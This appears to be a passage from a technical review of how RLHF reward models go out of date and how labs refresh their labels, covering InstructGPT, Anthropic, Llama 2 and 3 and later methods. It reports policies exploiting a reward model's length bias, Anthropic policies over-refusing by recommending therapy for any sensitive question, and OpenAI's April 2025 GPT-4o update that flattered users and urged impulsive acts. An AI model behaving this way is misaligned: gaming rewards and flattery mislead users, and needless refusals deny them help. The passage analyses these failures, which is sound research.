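The reward model was less accurate on the final policy's summaries, but labelers also disagreed more about them. The second figure for labelers is uncertain by about six points either way. The drop would be expected if the policy's summaries had simply become closer in quality, so it doesn't show whether the reward model had gone out of date again. If nearly all of a policy's summaries share a flaw that the reward model scores highly, comparing them with each other won't reveal it.

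A bias toward longer summaries persisted through all four generations, even though human labels were collected throughout the project. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time. When the improvement made the summary longer, the model scored the new version higher as often as people preferred it. The final policies' summaries were longer than the human-written ones, and length explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage over the supervised model.

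Another risk of collecting labels over a long period is that labelers' standards can change. To check for this, the team included comparisons between human-written summaries and summaries from the supervised model in most batches. If labelers had started to choose one kind more often, their standards had probably shifted. The rate at which they chose each kind stayed roughly constant, within the noise, which is reassuring about the old labels that every new reward model reused. But the check was rough, because the supervised model changed from one generation to the next and the comparisons would not have revealed a shift that affected only judgments of the reinforcement-learning policies.

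### A reward model that carried over to news

The same project also contains evidence that a reward model can last. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models only on summaries of Reddit posts, about two-thirds of which were about relationships. They then tested them on summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The larger reward model agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, almost the same as the 66.9% agreement between labelers. (For the smaller one, the paper gives 62.4% in one place and 64.8% in another.)

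On news, always choosing the longer summary would have matched the labelers 62.4% of the time, only about four points less often than the larger reward model did. On Reddit summaries from the supervised model, the same rule scored 56.9%, nearly 13 points below the reward model. Part of the reward model's success on news may come from its bias toward longer summaries, which labelers preferred more often there.

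The policies carried over as well. Labelers rated news summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality:

| Source of the summary | Average rating | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B supervised model, trained on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
| 6.7B policy, trained with human feedback on Reddit | 5.25 | 175 |
| 6.7B supervised model, trained on news | 5.40 | 300 |
| Human-written summary | 5.54 | 314 |
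| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

With no labels on news, the policy trained on human feedback came close to a model that had trained on news summaries, and it did so with much shorter texts. What it had learned from judgments of Reddit summaries was evidently useful elsewhere. That is a real saving, because a developer who had to buy a new set of labels for every kind of document would gain much less from a reward model. (The table also shows the limits of this test. Labelers gave their highest ratings to the opening sentences of the article.)

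Transfer to news, however, involves a change of prompts. The summaries that the reward model scored came from a supervised model trained on news and hadn't been optimized against the reward model, so no training process had pushed them toward its mistakes. A harder test would train a policy on news articles against the Reddit reward model and ask people whether its summaries kept improving. The project didn't include this test, so the result shows that existing labels can work for new topics, but not that they can work for a policy that keeps changing.

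### InstructGPT's labels

A summarizer has one task, and users of a general assistant ask for almost anything. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions for tasks such as writing stories, answering questions and brainstorming. About 40 contractors did the labeling. The team used three sets of prompts:

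- about 13,000 prompts with answers that labelers had written, used to fine-tune GPT-3 into a supervised model;
- about 33,000 prompts with several model-written answers that labelers had ranked, used to train the reward model;
- about 31,000 prompts with no human labels, used for reinforcement learning.

For each prompt in the second set, a labeler ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. With one ranking per prompt, the dataset would contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. These provide less information than the same number of separate judgments because some follow from others. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the preference for A over C is already implied.

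This overlap caused trouble at first. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model adjusted to the same answer up to eight times in a single pass through the data, and it overfit. They solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together, with the loss

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] · (sum over all pairs of log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)))

where y_w is the higher-ranked answer in a pair and y_l the lower-ranked one. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The method was also cheaper, because the network had to process each answer only once.

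InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. Larger reward models usually do better, but the team found that training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable. After training on a limited set of rankings, the smaller reward model scored every answer the policy wrote to the unlabeled prompts.

### The best case for labeling once

Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can keep repeating the cycle by collecting comparisons on the current best policy, then training a new reward model and policy. In practice, most of their comparison data came from supervised policies, and some came from policies trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm they used. Although this was close to one-time collection, the project produced a large improvement across a wide range of tasks. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter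 InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3.

InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 overstates what the reward model contributed, because GPT-3 had not been trained on human demonstrations. The rate fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. The supervised model is a more relevant baseline because it had learned from the demonstrations but not from the rankings. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against it, so the reward model and reinforcement learning still account for a substantial gain.

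The demonstrations may help explain why collecting most labels early worked. On tasks such as Pong, early comparisons failed because the starting policy almost never did what people wanted. A model trained on thousands of good answers already produces some good ones, so labelers' comparisons can train the reward model to recognize them before reinforcement learning begins. People still had to write the demonstrations, which is slower than ranking answers.

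The reward model also generalized to people who had not labeled its training data. The team divided the labelers into five groups and trained each reward model on four of them. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers in the omitted group with 69.6%. A separate set of contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labelers did. So the team did not need new labels just because the judges changed, at least when the new judges came from the same labeling companies.

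### How close it really came

"Most" and "some" could cover a wide range of proportions. They also describe the summarization project, where 77% of the labels involved no summary from a reinforcement-learning policy, yet the team collected three further rounds of labels. In either project, the minority of labels on outputs from reinforcement-learning policies could have mattered a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues did not train one version of InstructGPT without those labels and another with many more, so we can't tell from their results whether the labels they used were unnecessary, just enough or too few.

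OpenAI collected the prompts for InstructGPT in stages, although most of the answers did not come in stages. People rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so labelers wrote the prompts for the first InstructGPT models. OpenAI then let customers try early versions, trained only on demonstrations, and took most of its later prompts from what those customers typed. Labelers therefore ranked answers to requests that OpenAI could not have collected before it had a working model. If it had collected all its data at once, it would have had to use invented prompts.

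The policy also had limited freedom to move away from the labeled answers. Ouyang and colleagues added a KL penalty at every token specifically to reduce overoptimization. For the main InstructGPT models they also mixed in training on ordinary text, which added this term to the penalized reward:

γ · E[log π(z)]

Here z is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and E is the average over such passages. A larger γ puts more weight on predicting these passages well. The team added this term because reinforcement learning had made the model worse at some standard language tests. The term reversed most of the damage without making labelers like the answers less. InstructGPT shows that a reward model trained mostly on early labels can support one restrained round of improvement, but not how much further the same labels could have improved the policy.

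Some of InstructGPT's remaining mistakes suggested gaps in the labels. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that nobody could accurately predict it and listed several possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain facts, and the reward model learned to do the same. The model also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers thought this was because few training prompts contained a false premise.

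OpenAI's researchers believed that adversarial data collection, in which people look for a model's failures and label them, could greatly reduce both mistakes. That would require more human work, but not because the policy had drifted from the labeled answers. The hedging came from the labelers' instructions, so another round under the same instructions would probably have reinforced it. Correcting the answer to the socks question required new prompts, which labelers could have written at the start if anyone had thought of them.

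OpenAI also wanted to change what counted as a good answer. During training, labelers put helpfulness to the user first, even when a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluations, OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. Ouyang and colleagues called the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation and planned to work on refusals in later versions. A reward model trained on the existing rankings, which put helpfulness first, would keep rewarding helpful answers to harmful requests until someone supplied judgments based on the new priorities.

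## Training records: Anthropic's weekly rounds, Llama 2 and later systems

OpenAI collected most of InstructGPT's comparisons on models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. In the same year, 2022, Anthropic instead tried labeling the newest policy's responses and retraining on them, a cycle that Bai and colleagues proposed repeating "indefinitely". Meta later did much the same with its Llama models, on a far larger scale.

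### A week at Anthropic

Each round started with the best policy the team could train. They put it in a chat interface, where crowdworkers asked it for help with any text-only task. At every turn the worker saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation gave about four comparisons. The team mixed the new comparisons with the existing ones, trained new reward models on the mixture, and trained new policies against those reward models. They then put the new policies into the interface, and the next round began roughly a week after the last.

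The weekly rounds lasted about five weeks and followed two larger tranches of labels:

| Tranche | Where the responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | the starting model, with 52 billion parameters | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best-of-n | the starting model, usually the best of 16 responses | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Weekly rounds | policies trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 0 |

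The starting model had learned to respond as if every conversation began with a prompt describing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The weekly rounds supplied only about one in seven of the project's 162,000 comparisons.

Each new policy was trained from the starting model, not from the previous week's policy. Gao and colleagues' formula for k rounds assumes that each round continues from the last, so it doesn't apply directly here. Restarting also keeps the old comparisons useful, because a new policy's first responses resemble the starting model's, and the base tranche is the one that covers them.

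Bai and colleagues worried that reinforcement learning would make the responses too similar to be worth comparing. So they ran several policies in the interface at once, some from different points in the same training run and some from different weeks. This also showed them which policies the workers preferred. They called this mix a partial remedy, and the paper doesn't measure how much variety it restored.

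The labelers also changed during the project. When the team first reviewed its crowdworkers, about 20 people had supplied some 80% of the data, and researchers agreed with crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. The team thought the quality of the workforce probably improved over time, so some of the later labels' advantage in the equal-sized test described earlier may have come from better labelers instead of better responses to label.

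### What the weekly labels added

The team hoped the weekly rounds would make their reward models more reliable on high-scoring responses. When they tested a reward model only on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, its accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They thought three causes were acting together: good responses may be harder to tell apart, the training data contains few of them, and two high-scoring responses are usually close in quality. The weekly rounds directly address only the shortage of data, by adding labels for the newest policy's responses.

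A larger dataset can't have been the main benefit. For the helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted the rough formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

where P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. The weekly rounds raised D from 96,000 to 118,000. If the logarithm is natural, that adds about 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. The formula treats all comparisons as equally useful, so any larger benefit would have to come from which responses people compared, or from how well they compared them.

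To measure the policies themselves, the team converted crowdworkers' choices into Elo scores, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons and 200 points about 76%. Scores rose significantly while the weekly policies trained. The team roughly estimated that the final policies did at least about as well as the best of 64 responses from the starting model. Crowdworkers also preferred the final helpful and harmless policy to professional writers about 57% of the time, a lead of roughly 50 Elo points, though the authors advise caution about that result.

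A difference of 1 in the reward model's score should correspond to about 174 Elo points. By that measure, its scores during training still implied a much larger improvement than crowdworkers reported, even though it had been trained on all the weekly labels.

Much of the gap arose because the conversations differed between training and testing. During training, the policy wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. During testing, it and one other model wrote every response from the beginning. When the team had the reward model score the crowdworkers' actual conversations, its predictions came considerably closer to their choices. A chat policy changes its own prompts because each response becomes part of the next prompt. Labelers capture this shift when they hold whole conversations with the newest policy, but not when they judge single responses to old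 conversations.

Other evidence from the same project suggests that reward models can work outside their training data. Almost all the comparisons were between responses from 52-billion-parameter models, but policies more than fifty times smaller also improved when trained against the resulting reward models. Training was less stable for the smaller policies, and the team suspected this was because their responses were so unlike the ones people had compared.

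### Harmlessness labels that nobody renewed

The weekly rounds collected no harmlessness comparisons, although harmlessness had caused problems earlier in the project. Many policies had given the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, for example recommending therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure.

Bai and colleagues explained this by scoring the policy separately on the two kinds of prompt. Its responses to harmlessness prompts scored about as high as the best in the comparison data, while its responses to helpfulness prompts still scored well within the data's range. Training had gone too far on harmlessness and not far enough on helpfulness. A reward model can therefore go out of date for one kind of request while it is still useful for another, and a single figure for the policy's distance from its starting point would not show this.

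More labels of the same kind would not have solved the problem. In the harmlessness task, workers tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the *more* harmful of two responses, so the conversations became more harmful as they went on. These comparisons taught the reward model what to avoid but included few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. If a flat refusal counts as the least harmful response, a policy quickly learns to refuse and has little left to improve.

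The team partly fixed the problem without new labels by training the policy on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. For a fuller solution, they planned to ask workers to choose the best response to a harmful request. This would require new human judgments, mainly because workers had previously been asked to choose the worst response.

### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta used a similar cycle for Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of its Llama 2 language model, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, describe. Annotators wrote a prompt and chose between two responses, which came from different variants of the model to increase variety. They also rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta collected the results in weekly batches:

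| Batch | New comparisons | Running total | Average length of an example, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 547 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 653 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 662 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 724 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 817 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 1,008 |

Meta collected almost nine times as many labels as Anthropic and 22 times as many as OpenAI's summarization project. At $1 each, Meta's labels would cost more than $1.4 million. Reward models had allowed developers to get more training out of each human judgment, and Meta responded by buying more judgments.

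As the labels came in, the team trained five successive versions of the chat model by reinforcement learning. Up to the fourth version, they used only rejection sampling, which trains the chat model to imitate the largest model's best-of-n responses. They then added a stage of PPO, the algorithm OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

Touvron and colleagues say they labeled each new version's responses because of distribution shift. They write that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution", so it is important to collect comparisons on the latest model before training the next. They support this by citing earlier work rather than with their own measurement. A direct test would have kept one reward model fixed after an early batch, trained a later version of Llama 2-Chat against it, and asked people to compare the result with the version Meta built.

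The third version of Llama 2's chat model was trained only on samples from the second, and it got worse at some things that earlier versions did well, such as writing rhyming poems. The team fixed this by adding back the best samples from all earlier versions. These samples were training examples for the policy, not comparisons for the reward model, but the regression suggests that labeling only new responses is also risky.

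Meta did end one kind of human labeling early. After collecting 27,540 examples, it stopped paying people to write answers for the supervised stage that came before reinforcement learning. By then the model's own answers were often as good as the human-written ones, so the team moved the effort to comparing answers, which people could still do even when they couldn't easily write better ones.

### Accuracy from batch to batch

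Touvron and colleagues retrained reward models of several sizes as new batches of labels arrived and found that accuracy generally rose. It had not leveled off by the end, so they expected more labels to help further. A reward model trained on all fourteen batches has both more labels and more recent ones than a model trained on seven, so either difference could explain the improvement.

The final helpfulness reward model agreed with Meta's annotators 63.2% of the time. Its accuracy depended heavily on how different the two responses were:

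| Annotator's rating of the chosen response | Reward model agrees |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

The share of near ties rose sharply over the fourteen batches because the models were improving and annotators were often choosing between two good responses. As with OpenAI's final summarization policy, a reward model could therefore score lower on a later batch without being out of date.

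Two public reward models trained without Meta's labels, SteamSHP-XL and one from the Open Assistant project, agreed with Meta's annotators on helpfulness only 52.8% and 53.8% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-4, which had no special training for the task, agreed 58.6% of the time. The public reward models had learned from other models' outputs under other instructions, and they started from different language models than Meta's did. Their poor results show that a reward model can't simply be borrowed from another project, but not how fast Meta's own would have gone out of date.

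### Shift, size or prompts

Meta also had about 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets, slightly more than it collected itself. More than two-thirds came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the rest included Anthropic's chat comparisons and OpenAI's summary comparisons. The team used them to train the first reward models while Meta was still collecting its own. They later considered dropping the public data, since the reward model only had to judge Llama 2-Chat's responses, but kept it because it did no harm. They hoped the extra variety would make the reward model harder to exploit.

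Meta paid for 1.4 million comparisons of its own models' responses, even though public comparisons would have been a cheap way to get a bigger dataset. This suggests that the source of the labels mattered to the team. However, the public data also differed in its prompts and in what counted as a good answer, so Meta would have had reason to collect its own labels even if the chat model had never changed.

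The amount of data clearly mattered too. The last three batches supplied 45% of Meta's comparisons, largely because the company had hired more annotators and they had become faster with practice. Meta collected fourteen batches but trained only five reinforcement-learning versions, so many of the batches probably added labels for models that people had already been judging. A team concerned only with distribution shift could have collected one modest batch after each new version.

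The rounds also brought in new prompts. Meta asked annotators to begin with fairly simple requests and move on to more complex ones that would teach the model new skills. When the team trained a model on each batch and scored its responses with a single reward model, scores fell from batch to batch, which suggested that the prompts were getting harder. The team also deliberately collected longer conversations.

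Writing new prompts need not require human labor. A language model wrote 369,000 of the 506,000 prompts on which Anthropic trained policies with its earlier labels, and policies learned about as efficiently from these as from the crowdworkers' prompts. But a reward model still has to score the responses, and if the new prompts ask for something its training data lacks, no human judgments support its scores.

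Distribution shift best explains Meta's choice of which models' outputs to label, while the reward model's continuing improvement with more data better explains the number of labels. The published results aren't enough to separate the two effects. A cheaper plan might have worked, in which Meta collected a large general dataset once and then added a small batch for each new version, but nobody reports having tested it on Llama 2.

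Meta checked for overoptimization by scoring each version with a second, more general reward model trained on the public datasets and looking for signs that its scores were diverging from those of the first. The team saw none and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason. That is plausible, but the scores might have agreed without any updates if the policy had stayed close enough to its starting point. The two reward models could also have shared errors, as could those in Bai and colleagues' split-data test.

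Reward models also saved Meta some human work in choosing between versions. The team relied on reward-model scores for most decisions during development and ran human evaluations only on major versions. They got further human comparisons at no extra cost by pairing the old and new versions in the next week's labeling. The final human evaluation was less favorable to Llama 2-Chat than the automatic one. In GPT-4's evaluation, the latest version had a win rate of more than 60% against ChatGPT, while human raters preferred the largest Llama 2-Chat model 36% of the time, called it a tie 31.5% of the time, and preferred ChatGPT 32.5% of the time. The two evaluations used different prompts, so the difference may not be due entirely to the choice of judge.

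### Six rounds for Llama 3

Meta also trained its next generation of models in repeated rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training after pretraining, each with new human preference annotations. Meta now used DPO to train the policy on these annotations, but still used a reward model to select good responses for the supervised stage. It continued to collect new human comparisons even after dropping the reward model from the final step of training.

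Some of the labeled responses came from specialist models. Meta further trained a partly trained Llama 3 on a trillion tokens of mostly code, and used the resulting "code expert" to collect human annotations on programming in later rounds. It built another specialist for languages other than English, because the main model's training data was mostly English. Labelers could then judge better responses than the main model could write at that stage, whereas Anthropic's weekly rounds could only cover responses that an existing policy already produced.

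Some other training data included little human work. Human annotations made up 2.4% of the supervised data for seven languages besides English. For programming, Meta generated more than 2.7 million synthetic examples and checked many of them by running the code. The report says intensive human annotation could in theory have fixed the model's coding faults, but synthetic data was cheaper and did not depend on the annotators' expertise. The model learned to imitate these examples, which didn't replace the human comparisons but left fewer problems for them to correct.

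For Llama 3, existing comparisons were also enough for a new kind of task. Annotating examples with very long documents was too slow and tedious for people, so the team used synthetic examples to teach the supervised model to handle them. The DPO stage used only comparisons with short texts, which did not harm performance on long ones as long as the supervised model was already good at them. The team suspected this was because DPO used fewer training steps than the supervised stage, which would mean that the policy hadn't changed enough for the missing labels to matter.

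### Two rounds of tower building

Developers of systems other than language models also went back for more labels. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind trained agents that follow spoken-style instructions in a simulated 3D playroom. People watched a recording and marked moments when the agent made progress or went wrong, rather than comparing two attempts. If somebody marked progress between two moments, the reward model learned to score the later moment higher.

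For the instruction to build a tower, the team ran two full rounds. They first collected 55,000 episodes with an agent trained only to imitate people, and trained a reward model and a new agent. They then added 66,000 episodes collected with the new agent and trained both again. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than human players on the team's test for this task.

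Abramson and colleagues describe reward models like theirs as "local", meaning that they are useful only near the current policy, so people have to keep annotating as training proceeds. The tower experiment is consistent with that view, but it doesn't separate the effect of newer data from the effect of more data. The second reward model had more than twice as much data as the first, and the team didn't collect another 66,000 episodes with the original agent for comparison. They called for more research on how much the amount of data matters and on how best to alternate labeling with training.

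### Ratings from users

Once a model is public, its users can supply judgments without pay. ChatGPT lets them mark a response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI has used these ratings in training. The ratings seem to solve several problems that earlier projects faced, because they cover the current model's responses to people's actual requests and keep arriving as long as people use the product.

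On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. The company worried about the effects on mental health and emotional dependence, among other risks. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

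OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer post in May, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considered the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it said the changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

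An invented example shows how this can happen even if neither signal changes. Suppose the policy is trained on a weighted average of two scores,

R = (1 − w)·r + w·u

where r is the primary reward model's score, u is a score learned from user ratings, and w is the weight on the ratings. Compared with an honest answer, a flattering one loses 1 point on r and gains 2 points on u. With w = 0.2, flattery lowers the total by 0.4 points, so training discourages it. With w = 0.4, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points. Training now encourages it, even though the primary reward model objects as strongly as before.

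Fresh ratings wouldn't correct this error if users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, just as fresh labels didn't stop Ziegler and colleagues' summarizers from copying. Paid workers at Anthropic had a similar weakness. They often preferred responses that contained web addresses, even when the addresses didn't work. A developer can give paid labelers new instructions or further training, but users rate responses without instructions, based on how each one seems at that moment.

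*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's offline evaluations missed the problem. Testers had been asked to concentrate on tone and style, with no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some felt the model was slightly "off", but it did well in A/B tests, which compare how groups of users react to different versions, and those results persuaded OpenAI to release it. The A/B tests relied on the same kind of immediate approval as the new reward signal, so they were likely to favor the same fault.

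OpenAI's account is a diagnosis after the fact, not a controlled experiment, so it can't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. It does show that recent, plentiful human judgments can still make a model worse. The correction also came from people, but the testers who had doubts and the users who complained were judging the model's general behavior, whereas a thumbs-up rates a single response.

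OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction in its use of feedback. Long-term satisfaction should be a better guide to whether the model is good for its users, but it takes longer to measure than a click, and OpenAI may have already replaced the model by the time it has the results.

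## Attempts to replace the later rounds of human labels

Meta paid for fourteen batches of labels for Llama 2, but few developers can afford that. Some developers have looked for cheaper ways to keep a reward model useful, such as adapting it to new, unlabeled outputs or having a model supply the labels. On some tasks, they can replace the learned reward model with a program that checks the answer.

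### Spreading the scores apart

As a policy trains, its reward model tends to give increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt. In *MetaRM*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this on 1,000 prompts and took it as a sign that the reward model could no longer tell the policy's responses apart. Their method tries to restore the differences in score using only the original human comparisons and unlabeled samples from the current policy.

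For k responses s₁ to s_k to a prompt x, they measure how far apart the scores are with

J = (2/k²) · (sum over all pairs of σ(|r(x,sᵢ) − r(x,sⱼ)|))

Each training step then has three parts:

1. Starting from the reward model's parameters θ, take a small step that raises J on the new responses, giving θ′ = θ + η∇J(θ).
2. Using θ′, compute the ordinary loss L on a batch of the old human comparisons.
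3. Return to θ and adjust it in the direction that lowers that loss, θ ← θ − α∇L(θ′).

To a first approximation, L(θ′) equals L(θ) + η∇L·∇J. The added term is lowest when spreading the new scores apart also helps predict the old choices. Dou and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model learns more from the old comparisons that help distinguish the new responses.

J uses only the size of each score gap, so it can't be used to tell which of the new responses is better. In the straight-line example from the theory section, a slope of +0.6 puts an 81-word text 1.2 points above a 79-word one, and the correct slope of −0.6 puts it 1.2 points below. Both slopes give the same J, so the unlabeled texts can't be used to identify the correct one. Closer scores also aren't always a fault. Bai and colleagues found that responses from trained policies really were harder to tell apart, and an accurate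 reward model would score them closely too.

The team tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, using Anthropic's chat comparisons and OpenAI's summary comparisons. In each round they adapted the reward model to samples from the latest policy and then ran reinforcement learning again. People compared the results with the supervised starting model on 100 prompts per task:

| Round | Harmlessness, won–lost | Helpfulness, won–lost | Summaries, won–lost |
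|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48–20 | 44–17 | 54–30 |
| 2 | 63–9 | 65–8 | 57–31 |
| 3 | 72–6 | 69–2 | 63–22 |
| 4 | 68–5 | 65–12 | 77–16 |
| 5 | | | 69–19 |

One set of human labels therefore supported three or four rounds of improvement. With only 100 prompts, any single drop could be chance, but the win rate fell in the last round on all three tasks, and GPT-4's assessments also got worse each time. The reward model's score kept rising in the fourth round. The team acknowledged that they still needed people or GPT-4 to judge when to stop.

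It is less clear how much of the improvement came from adapting the reward model. In its best round, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 58–18 on harmlessness, 67–5 on helpfulness and 54–27 on summaries, but the ordinary policy apparently had only one round of training. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, also tested values of η from 0.000001 to 0.00001, and the average win rates stayed within about two points of the main results. That may mean the method is robust, but it would also happen if the adaptation step did little and most of the gain came from training in several rounds.

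### Making new outputs look like old ones

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses unlabeled outputs differently. Its method, DIAL, adds two small parts to a language model. A reward head learns from the labeled comparisons as usual. A critic head estimates the Wasserstein distance (the least work needed to move one distribution onto another) between the model's internal representations of the labeled and unlabeled texts. The language model learns to shrink this distance, so that what the reward head learns from the labeled texts also applies to the unlabeled ones.

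The paper justifies this with the bound

error on new texts ≤ error on old texts + (K/2) · W

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of texts and K limits how quickly the score can change from one text to a similar one.

The bound applies to the texts themselves, but DIAL aligns their representations, and it can align them wrongly. Suppose the old texts have 10 to 30 words and the new ones 70 to 90, with lengths spread evenly in both ranges. DIAL could match 30 words with 70 and 10 with 90, which would be correct because true quality in the example is 21 at both 30 and 70 words and 9 at both 10 and 90. But it could make the two sets just as indistinguishable by matching 10 with 70 and 30 with 90, and the reward model would then still score longer texts higher. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that the method can find such shortcuts and suggest using more varied unlabeled data.

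DIAL was tested on four kinds of shift. In the table below, the first three rows show accuracy, and the last shows how well the reward model's ranking of student essays correlated with human scores.

| Labeled texts and new texts | Old labels only | DIAL | Labels on the new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English answers, then Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | about 66% |
| Formal posts, then ordinary internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | about 73% |
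| Ten safety examples, then the full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of arguments, then whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

When only the language changed, unlabeled texts helped about as much as new labels, presumably because what makes an answer good stays much the same in Korean. DIAL recovered only about a seventh of the gain from new labels when the shift was from fragments to whole essays, which have qualities that fragments lack.

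None of those four tests involves a policy in training, but a smaller experiment does. Wu and Choudhury trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 227 prompts that test whether it refuses the right requests. Some only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. After each pass of reinforcement learning, they adapted the reward model to the policy's latest responses. The policy improved faster than one trained with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts, averaged over three runs. This is encouraging, but the task involves only two behaviors, complying and refusing, and the starting model could presumably do both, so the experiment doesn't test whether DIAL can evaluate behavior that the old labels never covered.

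### Labels from a model

Other developers keep the labeling step but give the work to a model. Anthropic researchers introduced this approach in *Constitutional AI* (2022). A language model compared pairs of responses against written principles, and its choices replaced human harmlessness labels. People still supplied the helpfulness labels. The paper named the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and Lee, Phatale and colleagues later compared it with RLHF in *RLAIF* (2023). According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the model's judgments can train a reward model or serve directly as rewards.

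A written principle is easier to change than a set of comparisons. A company that wants its assistant to refuse fewer medical questions can edit a sentence and have the model judge all the responses again, though someone has to check that the model applies the change as intended.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, wrote a detailed recipe for teams that can't afford fresh human labels. They trained one reward model on public preference data, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's human comparisons, and kept it fixed. They then took an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model through three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. In every round:

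1. the current policy wrote several responses to each prompt, half of them with more randomness than the rest;
2. the fixed reward model scored the responses;
3. the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a new comparison;
4. DPO trained the policy on all the comparisons collected so far.

AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a GPT model judges chat responses, gave these results (the AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length):

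| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | 22.5 | 22.4 |
| Three rounds with the fixed reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 |
| The same, with a penalty on length | 38.1 | 22.1 |
| Three rounds with another reward model, UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 |

The 60,000 prompts yielded up to 60,000 comparisons. At $1 each, human labels would have cost up to $60,000, and people would have had to read far more than two responses per prompt to find the best and worst. Even a small reward model can pick these responses. Dong and colleagues cite an earlier project in which a reward model with only 0.4 billion parameters helped produce a model that scored 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2.

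### Fresh samples without fresh human information

People had a part in Dong and colleagues' comparisons only before the rounds began. Let H stand for what people prefer, D for the original data, including everything the starting language model learned from human writing, and ℓ for the label that the reward model gives to a new pair. The reward model was computed from D, and its label depends only on that model and the pair it sees. So

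I(H; ℓ | D, x, y₁, y₂) = 0

where I is the mutual information, meaning how much ℓ could add to what someone already knew about H from D and the new pair. The added amount is zero however many pairs the reward model labels.

A reward model's labels can still help because a policy doesn't learn everything its reward model has learned. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a reward model generalizes better than a policy because recognizing a good response is easier than writing one. Zhang and colleagues' experiments with DPO were consistent with this conjecture. Fresh samples let the reward model correct the policy's current mistakes instead of those in an old dataset.

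This works only where the reward model scores the new outputs correctly. In the length example, fresh samples can move the policy from 20-word outputs to 50-word outputs, but past that point the labels push it in the wrong direction.

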